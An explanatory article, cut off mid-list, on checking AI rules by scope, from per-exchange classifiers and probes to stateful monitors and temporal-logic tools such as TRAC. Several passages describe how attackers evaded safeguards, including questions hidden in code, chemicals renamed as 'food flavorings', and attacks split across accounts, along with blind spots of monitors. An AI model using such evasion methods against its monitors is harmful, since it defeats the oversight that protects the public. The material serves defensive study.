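# Local and global rules for AI behaviour, and what it costs to check them

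## What is the difference between a local rule and a global one?

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (systems that act through software tools, for instance by sending e-mail or moving money) set rules for them and use software and human reviewers to check for breaches. A rule is local if one message and the system's response are enough to establish a breach. "Never print a card number" is local because a reviewer can check each response for a card number without seeing any others. A rule is global if a breach can be established only by looking at several exchanges together. For example, an assistant that may transfer at most $1,000 a day can break that rule by making three $400 transfers in one day, even though none of them looks wrong on its own.

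The distinction matters because much of today's checking covers only one message or one conversation. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out that standard safety monitors score a single agent's conversation at a time, so they cannot detect misuse that shows only across many accounts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes a similar point in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), writing that "a single message may seem harmless on its own" while a pattern within or across conversations is more worrying.

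### Records, monitors and scope

An exchange is one message to an AI system together with its response or action. The message can come from a person or a tool. When an agent looks something up in a database, for example, the result is its next input. A trajectory is the full ordered record of messages, tool calls and results in one run of the system. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives "transcript" and "trace" as other words for it. Vendors of logging software define a trace in different ways, as hamel.dev's *What is a trace?* (2025) notes, so "check the whole trace" can mean more reading on one platform than on another.

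A session is one conversation or one agent run. An account is the registered identity under which sessions take place. One account can have many sessions, and one person can open many accounts. A monitor is a program or model that reads an AI system's activity and flags or blocks suspected breaches. Some monitors judge each record in isolation, while a stateful monitor also uses information from earlier records.

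The scope of a rule is the smallest set of records from which a reader could establish that the rule was broken. For example, a rule against printing card numbers has a scope of one exchange, because the exchange containing the number is enough to establish the breach, even if a reader finds it by reading a year of logs.

### Rules in order of scope

The card-number rule has a narrow scope of one exchange. The payment industry's standards council explains the official version in PCI SSC's *How can an entity meet PCI DSS requirements for PAN masking*. A screen or report may show at most the leading digits that identify the card's issuer and the last four digits, unless the company has documented a business reason for showing more. This exception makes the label "local" fit a little less well, because a monitor can't tell from the exchange alone whether the clerk at the screen has such a reason,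 and so must also know the clerk's role. The rule is still local because the monitor doesn't need to see any other exchange.

The rule "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed" applies to a whole trajectory. The example comes from *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), which adapts methods for checking safety-critical software to language models. A reader can't tell from the shipping order alone whether payment was confirmed. The confirmation may be three steps earlier or three hundred, so to establish a breach, a reader has to check everything before the order and find no confirmation.

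Some breaches show up only across several sessions with the same user. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment, mentions a booking code in another session, and later finds a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. An assistant with long-term memory can then state where the user is going, when and why. Doing so would break the rule "do not state a private fact that only the combination reveals". Yang and colleagues built 288 synthetic cases like this and checked the scope of each one directly. Three validators read every session in isolation, and all three had to reject the private fact each time. At least two had to recover it from the full history, and all three had to reject it again when one cross-reference between sessions was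 broken. This procedure in effect tests a rule's scope, and it isn't specific to privacy.

An even wider rule is "do not help carry out one attack in pieces". Brown and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used the coding agent Claude Code to target thirty victims. An outside program split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. Dividing a forbidden task into parts that each look permissible is called task splitting. An attacker who also uses a different account for each part removes the shared login that would have linked them.

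A rule such as "treat equally placed applicants alike" is at the far end, because it applies to a whole population. If a lender's system turns down one applicant, the refusal may be defensible. Even a matched pair with different outcomes proves little, because these models' output varies from run to run, according to Anthropic's guide, and the same applicant might have fared differently on a second try. Evidence of a breach has to come from rates over many comparable people. A developer guide from OpenAI describes a similar method for agents in general, in which each completed run is graded before looking for patterns that recur across many runs.

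As rules become more global, it gets harder to know which records belong together. The amount of text does not always grow, since a single agent run can be longer than a year of one person's chats. The system's own log shows which records belong to a trajectory, and the account usually identifies one user's sessions. For an attack spread over many accounts, somebody has to infer which records are connected, and the attacker has reason to hide the connection. For equal treatment, somebody has to decide who counts as equally placed, which is partly a moral question.

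### The formal version

A rule is a function *f* that takes a sequence of exchanges *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ and returns "kept", "broken" or "undecided". This is close to the definition in Alamdari and colleagues, for whom a monitor is a program that computes *f*. "Broken" means that nothing the system does later can make the sequence comply with the rule, "kept" means that nothing later can make it violate the rule, and "undecided" covers the rest. Under the shipping rule, the sequence for a single order starts out undecided. It becomes kept if payment is confirmed before the goods go out, and broken if the goods go out first. "Never print a card number" stays undecided for as long as the system runs, unless the system prints one.

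A rule is local if, for every sequence,

*f*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) = broken exactly when *f*(*e*ₖ) = broken for at least one *k*,

where *f*(*e*ₖ) is the verdict on one exchange read as though it were the entire record. The "exactly when" can fail in either direction, and the two failures hurt a monitor that reads one exchange at a time in different ways.

In the example of the three $400 transfers, each exchange passes on its own but the sequence breaks the rule, and the monitor misses the breach. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses its title as the name for agent runs like this, in which a separate check on each action would likely approve them all. A similar problem arises with payment card numbers. Two systems may each store a permitted fragment of the same card number, but if they keep different digits, someone who sees both fragments can rebuild much more of it. PCI SSC's *Are truncated Primary Account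 Numbers (PAN) required to be protected* therefore calls for extra controls to prevent the fragments from being matched.

The shipping rule fails in the opposite way. A shipping order breaks the rule if it is the entire record, because no payment comes before it, but the sequence "payment confirmed, goods shipped" is fine. However it is tuned, a monitor that sees only the shipping order must either block every shipment, including those that customers have paid for, or allow them all.

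Computer scientists have long made this distinction for ordinary programs. Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, defines an invariant as a condition that must hold in every state a program can reach, which makes it similar to a local rule. His example of a rule that is not an invariant is that a cash machine may pay out money only after a correct PIN, because no single state shows whether the machine has complied.

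The definition allows the sequence to cover more than one run. It can hold exchanges from many sessions and accounts, each tagged with its source, and *f* works as before. Three verdicts are rather coarse for judging equal treatment. Alamdari and colleagues also let *f* return a number, such as how often some event occurs. A gap in approval rates fits that form better, though somebody must still choose how large a gap counts as a breach.

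Somebody must also write *f*. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, ties every test scenario to one of seven short written policies, arguing that it is meaningless to talk of detecting violations without one. The same action can be a violation under one policy and routine work under another. An agent that reviews code may not touch live systems at all, while an agent that handles deployments may work on them if it has approval and follows its written procedures.

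"Local" and "global" are descriptive labels, and published work uses several others that do not quite match them. *TRACE* (2026) describes per-turn guardrails, which give good "local moderation" but miss evidence spread over several turns. *PASTABench* (2026) contrasts step-level with trajectory-level evaluation and criticises the latter for usually giving a verdict only after the run has ended, which is a point about timing as much as scope. Alamdari and colleagues use "temporally extended" to describe a rule, whereas "stateful" describes a monitor. Azarafrooz contrasts "cross-session" threats with "session-bound" detectors. The term most likely to confuse is Brown and colleagues' "local monitor", which reads the current request with the whole conversation before it. That monitor could catch a premature shipment, so it is local in a broader sense than the one defined here.

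### Scope and difficulty

It is tempting to suppose that local rules are the easy ones. Some are, but scope and difficulty of judgement vary independently.

| | Easy to judge | Hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Never print a full card number | Give only correct legal advice |
| **Global** | Stay under the daily transfer limit | Do not help carry out one attack in pieces |

A local rule can be harder to judge than a global one. Whether legal advice is correct is a question about one exchange, but two competent lawyers may disagree about it even with everything the system said in front of them. The daily transfer limit needs records from the whole day, yet a program can enforce it by adding up the amounts and comparing the total with a fixed number. Rules of the same scope can also differ in how hard they are to judge. Alamdari and colleagues pair the shipping rule with another about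 order, that an agent must warmly greet the customer and give its identification number before going on. A program can recognise an identification number, but warmth is harder to judge.

An example in Anthropic's guide fills all four cells. An agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer, and the suggested checks include a refund of at most $100 (one action, a simple comparison), a clear explanation of the outcome (one message, a matter of opinion), a limit of ten turns (the whole conversation, a count) and a response grounded in the policy the agent looked up earlier (several steps, a judgement about meaning). The guide assigns such checks to code, language models or human experts. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. A language model can handle nuance, but it costs more and has to be calibrated against human judgement. Human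 experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

Problems on the two axes also need different remedies. A more capable model may well be better at judging legal advice, but no model can work out the day's total from one transfer, because the information isn't there. Checking the rules in the bottom row therefore requires records before judgement.

### Measuring mistakes, and counting costs

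Recall is the share of real breaches that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100%, so neither figure means much without the other. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real breaches. Brown and colleagues hid 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones in one of their test streams, a base rate of about 1%. When breaches are that rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

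For a local rule, the obvious unit to count is the exchange. For a global rule, there is more than one possible unit, and the choice affects the result. Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but they count false positives by conversation. An attack stopped at its last step therefore scores the same as one stopped at its first, so they also report how many turns the attacker got through before detection. The choice of innocent cases also affects the result. Azarafrooz reports false alarms separately for bland traffic and for legitimate work that resembles an attack, because a monitor tested only on bland traffic can look excellent.

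Checking a rule can require computing, memory and the linking of records, and it can cause delays, false alarms and loss of users' privacy. For a local rule, the computing per request stays the same however much traffic came before. For a monitor that compares records, Brown and colleagues calculate that comparing a new request with each of *N* earlier transcripts takes work proportional to *N*, and regrouping the whole collection takes work proportional to *N*². OpenAI warns developers on its *Safety checks* page that it may hold back a response to a suspect user while it runs further checks. A stateful monitor also needs memory to store past records, which can range from every message ever received to the buffer of 50 high-ranking fragments that Azarafrooz tests.

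Linkage means establishing that records from different sessions or accounts belong to the same actor or effort. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a stable identifier for each of their users. The identifier does not carry over between sessions or interfaces by itself, and a blocked user can try to open a new account. Poor linkage also means that a false alarm can affect more people. OpenAI rates requests to its newer models by risk and counts each organisation's high-risk requests. If these continue for too long, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation. OpenAI can block a single person if the developer supplies identifiers, but without them everyone at a company could lose access because of a handful of misread requests.

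Checking a rule intrudes more on privacy as the rule's scope widens. To confirm that an AI printed a card number, a reviewer needs to see only one exchange. When OpenAI's reviewers assess a flagged account, they look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, under limits on what they may access. A monitor for attacks spread over many accounts has to examine even more data, because there is no way to tell in advance whose records matter. Brown and colleagues' monitor compares each request with groups of earlier requests drawn from all other users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

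## How well can a single exchange be checked, and at what cost?

Software can check a local rule with fixed code or a classifier. Fixed code tests a condition a programmer wrote out in full. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to break the rule.

Fixed code works well when a breach has a recognisable form. To enforce "never print a card number", a program can look for runs of digits of the right length and then test the last digit, which a public formula derives from the others. An order number of the same length will usually fail that test. For an agent, a program can check each proposed action against a list of permitted ones, or a refund against a $100 cap, before the agent acts. Such checks are weaker on free text, where a card number spelled out in words gets past a search for digits. Caps and lists of actions are harder to evade, because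 a payment tool accepts an amount only as a number in a fixed field.

Companies use classifiers to enforce rules like "do not help anyone make a chemical weapon". A list of forbidden phrases could not enforce this rule, because a request can come in any language or wording, and much of the vocabulary is also used in ordinary chemistry.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's detailed tests of a way to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. The paper focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need many detailed answers in a row.

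The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of restricted and permitted content. The chemical-weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as restricted and explaining high-school chemistry as permitted. The permitted content keeps the classifier from flagging all chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes questions covering both kinds of content, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. Sharma and colleagues added a pool of harmless text from contractors, so they didn't need users' conversations for that pool.

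They trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is still producing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and estimates at each token whether the full answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A single high score is therefore final, and the training takes this into account. By the later stages, the prediction after *T* tokens is the highest score up to that point,

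*p*(harmful | first *T* tokens) = max(*s*₁, …, *s*_T),

where *s*ₜ is the classifier's score at token *t*. A brief spike in the middle of a harmless answer then counts as an error in training, as it would in use.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the best-known results come from different ones. For the first version, they invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers, counting those with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions. But this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

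The second version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons and was tested against automated attacks. Among attacks built from techniques absent from the training data, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, and the computing required rose by 23.7%. These increases are tolerable, but Sharma and colleagues did not put this lighter version through the bug bounty.

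People later broke classifiers of the same design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that worked. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In the other, the attacker has the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, but the rule covered the whole exchange. The attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the guarded model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

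Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with its prompt. It reads the whole conversation, so in a long chat it is closer to the conversation monitors that companies use against task splitting. They then reduced the computation it needed in two steps. Paid attackers tried to break each system, and a jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

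| System | Computing (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

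The saving in computing is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the guarded model. The ranking by robustness is much less certain because the counts are small. A second serious jailbreak in the last round would have doubled the rate to 0.010 per thousand attempts, slightly higher than the rates for the two preceding systems. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks against the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

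The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the older figure of 0.38%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is closer to a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

### Why a cheap first check saves so much

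In the last two systems, a cheap check reads every exchange and passes only the doubtful ones to a larger classifier. Suppose the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap check costs *c*, and a share *q* of exchanges goes on to the larger one. The average cost per exchange is then

*c* + *q*.

Cunningham and colleagues' small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's compute. Most of that came from the small classifier, because it had to read everything. The final system uses a probe that needs almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to roughly 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, in line with the eightfold saving they report.

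The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because a flag only leads to a second reading and the user notices nothing, but it must miss few attacks, because the larger classifier checks only the exchanges it flags. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks. They note that OpenAI also filters in two stages, but that its first stage checks only the topic, such as whether a text is about biology.

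### Probes and long inputs

A probe is a small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for running even a small separate model.

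Probes also make somewhat different mistakes from classifiers that read text. The final Anthropic system therefore combines the two scores whenever the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

Google has put probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts could fail badly on long ones. The long test inputs were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks, because a harmful request of a few lines hardly moves an average over so much harmless code. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 82% of the harmless inputs, since a few of so many tokens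 are likely to score high by chance.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long innocent inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, had similar results when asked to judge the same inputs, missing 6.1% of the attacks and flagging 0.7% of the innocent inputs. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

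Better design could therefore largely fix the problem of length, at least on synthetic inputs. Disguise was harder to deal with. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, and 26% of those that built up over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and 14%. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% to Flash, the overall error rate was lower than for either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination that beat Flash alone at around a fiftieth of its cost. Both results had wide margins of error. All of these tests covered only inputs, so they don't show how well the probes would judge answers.

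### How false alarms add up

Each extra token gave the highest-score probe another chance to raise a false alarm, and each extra exchange does the same for a session. If a monitor flags an innocent exchange with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an innocent session of *n* exchanges at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a checker has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per exchange and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 30 innocent exchanges is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. At the same rate, false positives could interrupt about 26% of innocent agent runs of 300 exchanges.

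Errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone revising for a chemistry exam may repeatedly set off a weapons classifier, while someone planning a holiday never does. If errors clustered completely, so that every exchange in a session raised a false alarm or none did, the 0.1% rate would affect only 0.1% of sessions. The true share of 30-exchange sessions affected lies between 0.1% and 3%. Clustering means that fewer people get false alarms, but those who do get many more of them.

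Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, and may redirect a blocked request to a less capable model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing that triggered these safeguards. The average loss in performance across all traffic can be small even when the loss in one subject is this large.

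The same arithmetic can work against attackers. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all ten of ten steps is about 0.6%. But a universal jailbreak removes that independence, because a method that worked on the first question will probably work on the next. This is a large part of why such jailbreaks are dangerous.

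A company can change the number of false alarms by moving the threshold or improving the classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, to reduce the risk of missing a harmful one. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

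Improving the classifier takes longer, but it can reduce false alarms without simply letting more harm through. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it rewrote the biology constitution to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't give recall figures from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier misses more breaches than the old one.

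### Training and auditing

That revision took only weeks, partly because the rule is local. Each training example is one exchange with one label, and a person or a model can label it without knowing about the user's other conversations. When the rule changes, developers can generate new examples for just the categories that changed. The verdict on one exchange doesn't depend on the verdict on any other, so a thousand machines can check a thousand exchanges at once.

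Outside auditors can also repeat a test and see whether the result holds, if they have the written rule, the exchange and access to the same version of the classifier. Bug bounties depend on this, because a participant submits a prompt that the company then tries itself. US government researchers could test Fable 5's old and new safeguards for a similar reason. These tests don't require other customers' records.

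A probe needs the guarded model's activations, though, so someone who has only the text of an exchange can't reproduce its score. A test can also go wrong outside the classifier. In Sharma and colleagues' bug bounty, a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had fired, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak until they found the cause. The grading also gave some of the highest scores to reports whose very long answers picked up points through sheer volume, and Sharma and colleagues judged many of these much less useful than their scores implied.

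### What a single-exchange check cannot see

The same exchange can break a rule in one history and keep it in another, as when a shipping order is allowed only after payment. A monitor that reads only the exchange flags it with the same probability, *r*, in both histories, so its recall and false-positive rate on such pairs are both *r*, however good its model is. A local check alone therefore can't deal with task splitting, or with an effort spread over many accounts, when each piece looks the same as ordinary work.

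Sometimes no exchange contains the missing fact. Companies hire security professionals to test their systems by breaking into them, and these professionals' requests can be identical to a criminal's. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. For Fable 5, it decided to block this kind of work, even by professionals with permission, until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

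## Which rules can be checked as events arrive, and which cannot?

To enforce "no shipping until payment", a monitor has to track earlier events. The form of a rule determines how much history the monitor needs and whether it can ever reach a verdict. An agent breaks some rules at a definite moment, and a monitor can catch the breach as it happens. Under other rules, the agent can always comply later, so no finite log can prove a breach. Computer scientists developed this theory for ordinary programs, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI agents.

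### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule that forbids something. In *Liveness*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport tests for one by asking whether a finite portion of any run that breaks the rule is enough to show the breach. The shipping rule passes because, if the goods leave before payment, the log up to that moment is enough to prove the breach, and a payment the next day doesn't undo it. "Safety" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with danger, so "Never use the word 'delighted' in an e-mail" is a safety property too.

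A liveness property is a rule that requires something to happen but sets no deadline, such as "pay every invoice eventually". However long an agent has left an invoice unpaid, it could still pay later. A monitor can therefore report that the invoice is outstanding, but never that the agent has broken the rule.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave both ideas exact definitions. They treat a rule as the set *P* of runs that it permits, and a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops counts as repeating its last state forever). Let *α* be a finite record and *β* an infinite continuation of it. Then:

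- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* begins with some *α* such that *αβ* is outside *P* for every *β*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every *α* has at least one *β* such that *αβ* is in *P*.

A run that breaks a safety property therefore reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property, whereas any finite record can still be extended to satisfy a liveness property.

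Alpern and Schneider also proved that every rule about single runs is a safety property and a liveness property combined. To see this for a rule *P*, let *S* permit every run that never passes a point of no return for *P*, and let *L* permit every run except those in *S* but not in *P*. A run in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*. *S* is a safety property by construction. *L* is a liveness property because every finite record has a continuation that *L* permits. If the record has a continuation in *P*, *L* permits that one. Otherwise the record has already passed a point of no return, so all its continuations lie outside *S* and *L* permits them.

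Their example of such a mixture is "until". Strictly, "no shipping until payment" means that no goods go out before payment and that payment eventually happens. A monitor can catch breaches only of the first requirement, which is the safety part. This is probably the part that matters to a shop, since a customer who abandons an order hasn't done anything wrong.

A company can make the invoice rule checkable by adding a deadline, such as 30 days. If the log shows no payment by the end of day 30, the agent has broken the new rule. The new rule is stricter, since an agent that pays on day 40 breaks it but would have complied with the old one. With a shorter deadline, the company finds neglected invoices sooner but also flags more invoices that the agent would have paid anyway.

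### What a monitor can prevent

Detecting a breach is easier than preventing one. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about other runs or future steps, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that, under these limits, it can enforce only safety properties.

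In one of his examples, a seller has taken a customer's money, and the only action the rule now allows is providing the service. A monitor can block every other action, but it can't make the seller provide the service, and a seller that stops working still complies with the rule.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties by stopping the program. "No user waits more than 30 seconds for access" is a safety property, because a wait of 31 seconds proves a breach. But time keeps passing after the program stops, so the monitor can't prevent the breach. If the limit were 30 program steps, stopping the program would prevent a breach, although the user would still be waiting.

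An invoice deadline has the same problem. A monitor can report a breach after day 30, but blocking the agent won't get the invoice paid. The monitor needs to be able to do more than block actions, such as paying the invoice itself or alerting a person on day 28.

Schneider also notes that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule enforces the original one too, but it also stops runs that obey the original. A monitor that stops every run, for example, would enforce any safety property. Several monitors running together enforce all their rules, so a company can write many short rules instead of one long one and check each separately.

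### Writing a rule in temporal logic

A program can check rules about order only if they are written in a precise language. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. An LTL formula combines propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as *paid* or *ship*. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "implies". Four other operators refer to time.

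| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ○*p* (next) | *p* is true at the next step | □(*take* → ○*examine*): after taking an item, examine it at the next step |
| □*p* (always) | *p* is true now and at every later step | □(*red light* → *stop*): always stop at red lights |
| ◇*p* (eventually) | *p* is true now or at some later step | □(*invoice* → ◇*paid*): pay after every invoice |
| *p* U *q* (until) | *q* becomes true at some point, and *p* is true at every step before then | ¬*ship* U *paid*: no shipping until payment |

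A short formula can permit more than its author meant. If two invoices arrive and the agent then makes one payment, the formula in the third row is satisfied for both invoices, because *paid* became true after each of them arrived. To tell the invoices apart, the author needs propositions specific to each one, such as *invoice 17* and *paid 17*, and a copy of the rule for each invoice.

### Checking a log by rewriting the rule

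A monitor can check an LTL rule by progression, which means rewriting the rule after each event into whatever the rest of the log must still satisfy. Write prg(*φ*) for the result of rewriting formula *φ* after the current event. Alamdari and colleagues give these rewriting rules, among others:

prg(*p*) = true if *p* is true at this step, and false otherwise

prg(○*φ*) = *φ*

prg(□*φ*) = prg(*φ*) ∧ □*φ*

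prg(◇*φ*) = prg(*φ*) ∨ ◇*φ*

prg(*φ* U *ψ*) = prg(*ψ*) ∨ (prg(*φ*) ∧ (*φ* U *ψ*))

The monitor leaves "not", "and" and "or" in place and rewrites the formulas inside them. The last line covers "until". If *ψ* is true now, the log has satisfied the rule. If not, *φ* must be true now, and the whole rule carries over to the next step.

Let *R* be the shipping rule, ¬*ship* U *paid*, and take a log of four events:

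| Step | Event | True propositions | Rewriting | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer places an order | none | false ∨ (true ∧ *R*) | *R* |
| 2 | Agent reserves the goods | none | false ∨ (true ∧ *R*) | *R* |
| 3 | Bank confirms payment | *paid* | true ∨ (true ∧ *R*) | true |
| 4 | Agent ships the goods | *ship* | true | true |

The verdict is "undecided" after the first two steps and "kept" from the third onwards. If the agent had shipped the goods at step 3 instead, the rewriting would have given false ∨ (false ∧ *R*), which is false, so the verdict would be "broken" and a payment at step 4 couldn't change it.

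At any point, what remains of this rule is one of three values, *R*, true or false. The monitor can therefore discard each event after processing it and keep only that value for each order, however long the log grows. The rule's scope is still the whole trajectory, but a monitor that has been reading since the start needs almost no memory. Carrying a short summary forward like this can also help with other kinds of global rule.

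Some rules need more memory. Schneider's example is a program in which a value must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. The monitor has to store that sum, which can grow without limit. He saw no sign that practical security rules need much storage. The $1,000 daily transfer limit fits that view, since the monitor needs only one running total per account and can reset it each night.

Complicated rules can also take a lot of memory and time to check. *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, by Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, gives upper limits on the memory and time needed to monitor an LTL formula, and these limits grow exponentially with the formula's size. They are worst cases, and the shipping rule is too short for them to be a problem.

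A monitor can also skip events that wouldn't change what remains of the rule. For the shipping rule, it needs to process only payment confirmations and shipping orders. Schneider warns that someone can then get around the monitor by corrupting the filter that selects events.

All of this assumes that the monitor receives the right propositions. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the proposition *send* covers every way of sending a message, and some may be deep inside the system. An AI agent might ship goods by calling a warehouse tool, e-mailing a courier or asking another agent to do it. If the monitor recognises only the warehouse tool, it will miss the other two, however good its logic is.

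### TRAC: a language model labels, logic judges

In an ordinary program, a monitor can often read the propositions directly from the program's operations. AI agents act partly through free text, so the monitor needs a way to decide whether a message counts as a warm greeting or a payment confirmation. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model for these judgements and LTL to check the order of events. They call the method TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance).

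At each step, a labeller reads the latest exchange, or more of the history if necessary, and lists the propositions that are true. Progression then rewrites each rule and produces a verdict. TRAC also keeps a "witness", which lists every step that changed what remained of the rule, with that step's input, output and labels. An investigator can use it to trace the verdict without rereading the whole log.

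Most monitors of this kind compile the rules into an automaton, a fixed diagram of states and transitions. TRAC instead keeps each rule as a separate formula, so a company can see which rule the agent broke, and add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything. The basic version stops checking a rule once it reaches a final verdict. A second version, used in the experiments, then restarts the rule so that it can count repeated breaches.

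Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeller never reports a false proposition and never omits a true one. Sound here means that every "broken" or "kept" verdict TRAC returns is correct.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that TRAC reaches every verdict as early as possible. Suppose a company writes a rule that requires a refund eventually but also forbids refunds, ◇*refund* ∧ □¬*refund*. No run can satisfy this rule, but after each step without a refund, progression returns the same formula, so TRAC keeps returning "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that such cases are rare in real specifications.

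### How TRAC compares with a language model reading the log

An alternative is to give a language model the rules and the log and ask it to find the breaches. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches in three simulated environments. In a delivery problem called IPC-Trucks, an agent plans the transport of 20 packages in one truck under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In the text game TextWorld, the agent cooks a meal under four rules. In ScienceWorld, it carries out an experiment with a thermometer under five rules, one of which requires it to measure a substance's temperature before putting the substance in a box.

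One of the cooking rules lets the agent take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. An auditor must report a breach at the fourth step and not before. Other rules in the set, such as "do not drop things", are local.

Several language-model agents attempted these tasks with instructions to follow the rules, and sometimes broke them. Alamdari and colleagues then tried four ways of auditing the logs:

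- a language model that received only the log and the rules
- the same, with one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule
- the same again, with a correct list of the true propositions at every step
- TRAC, with a language model as the labeller.

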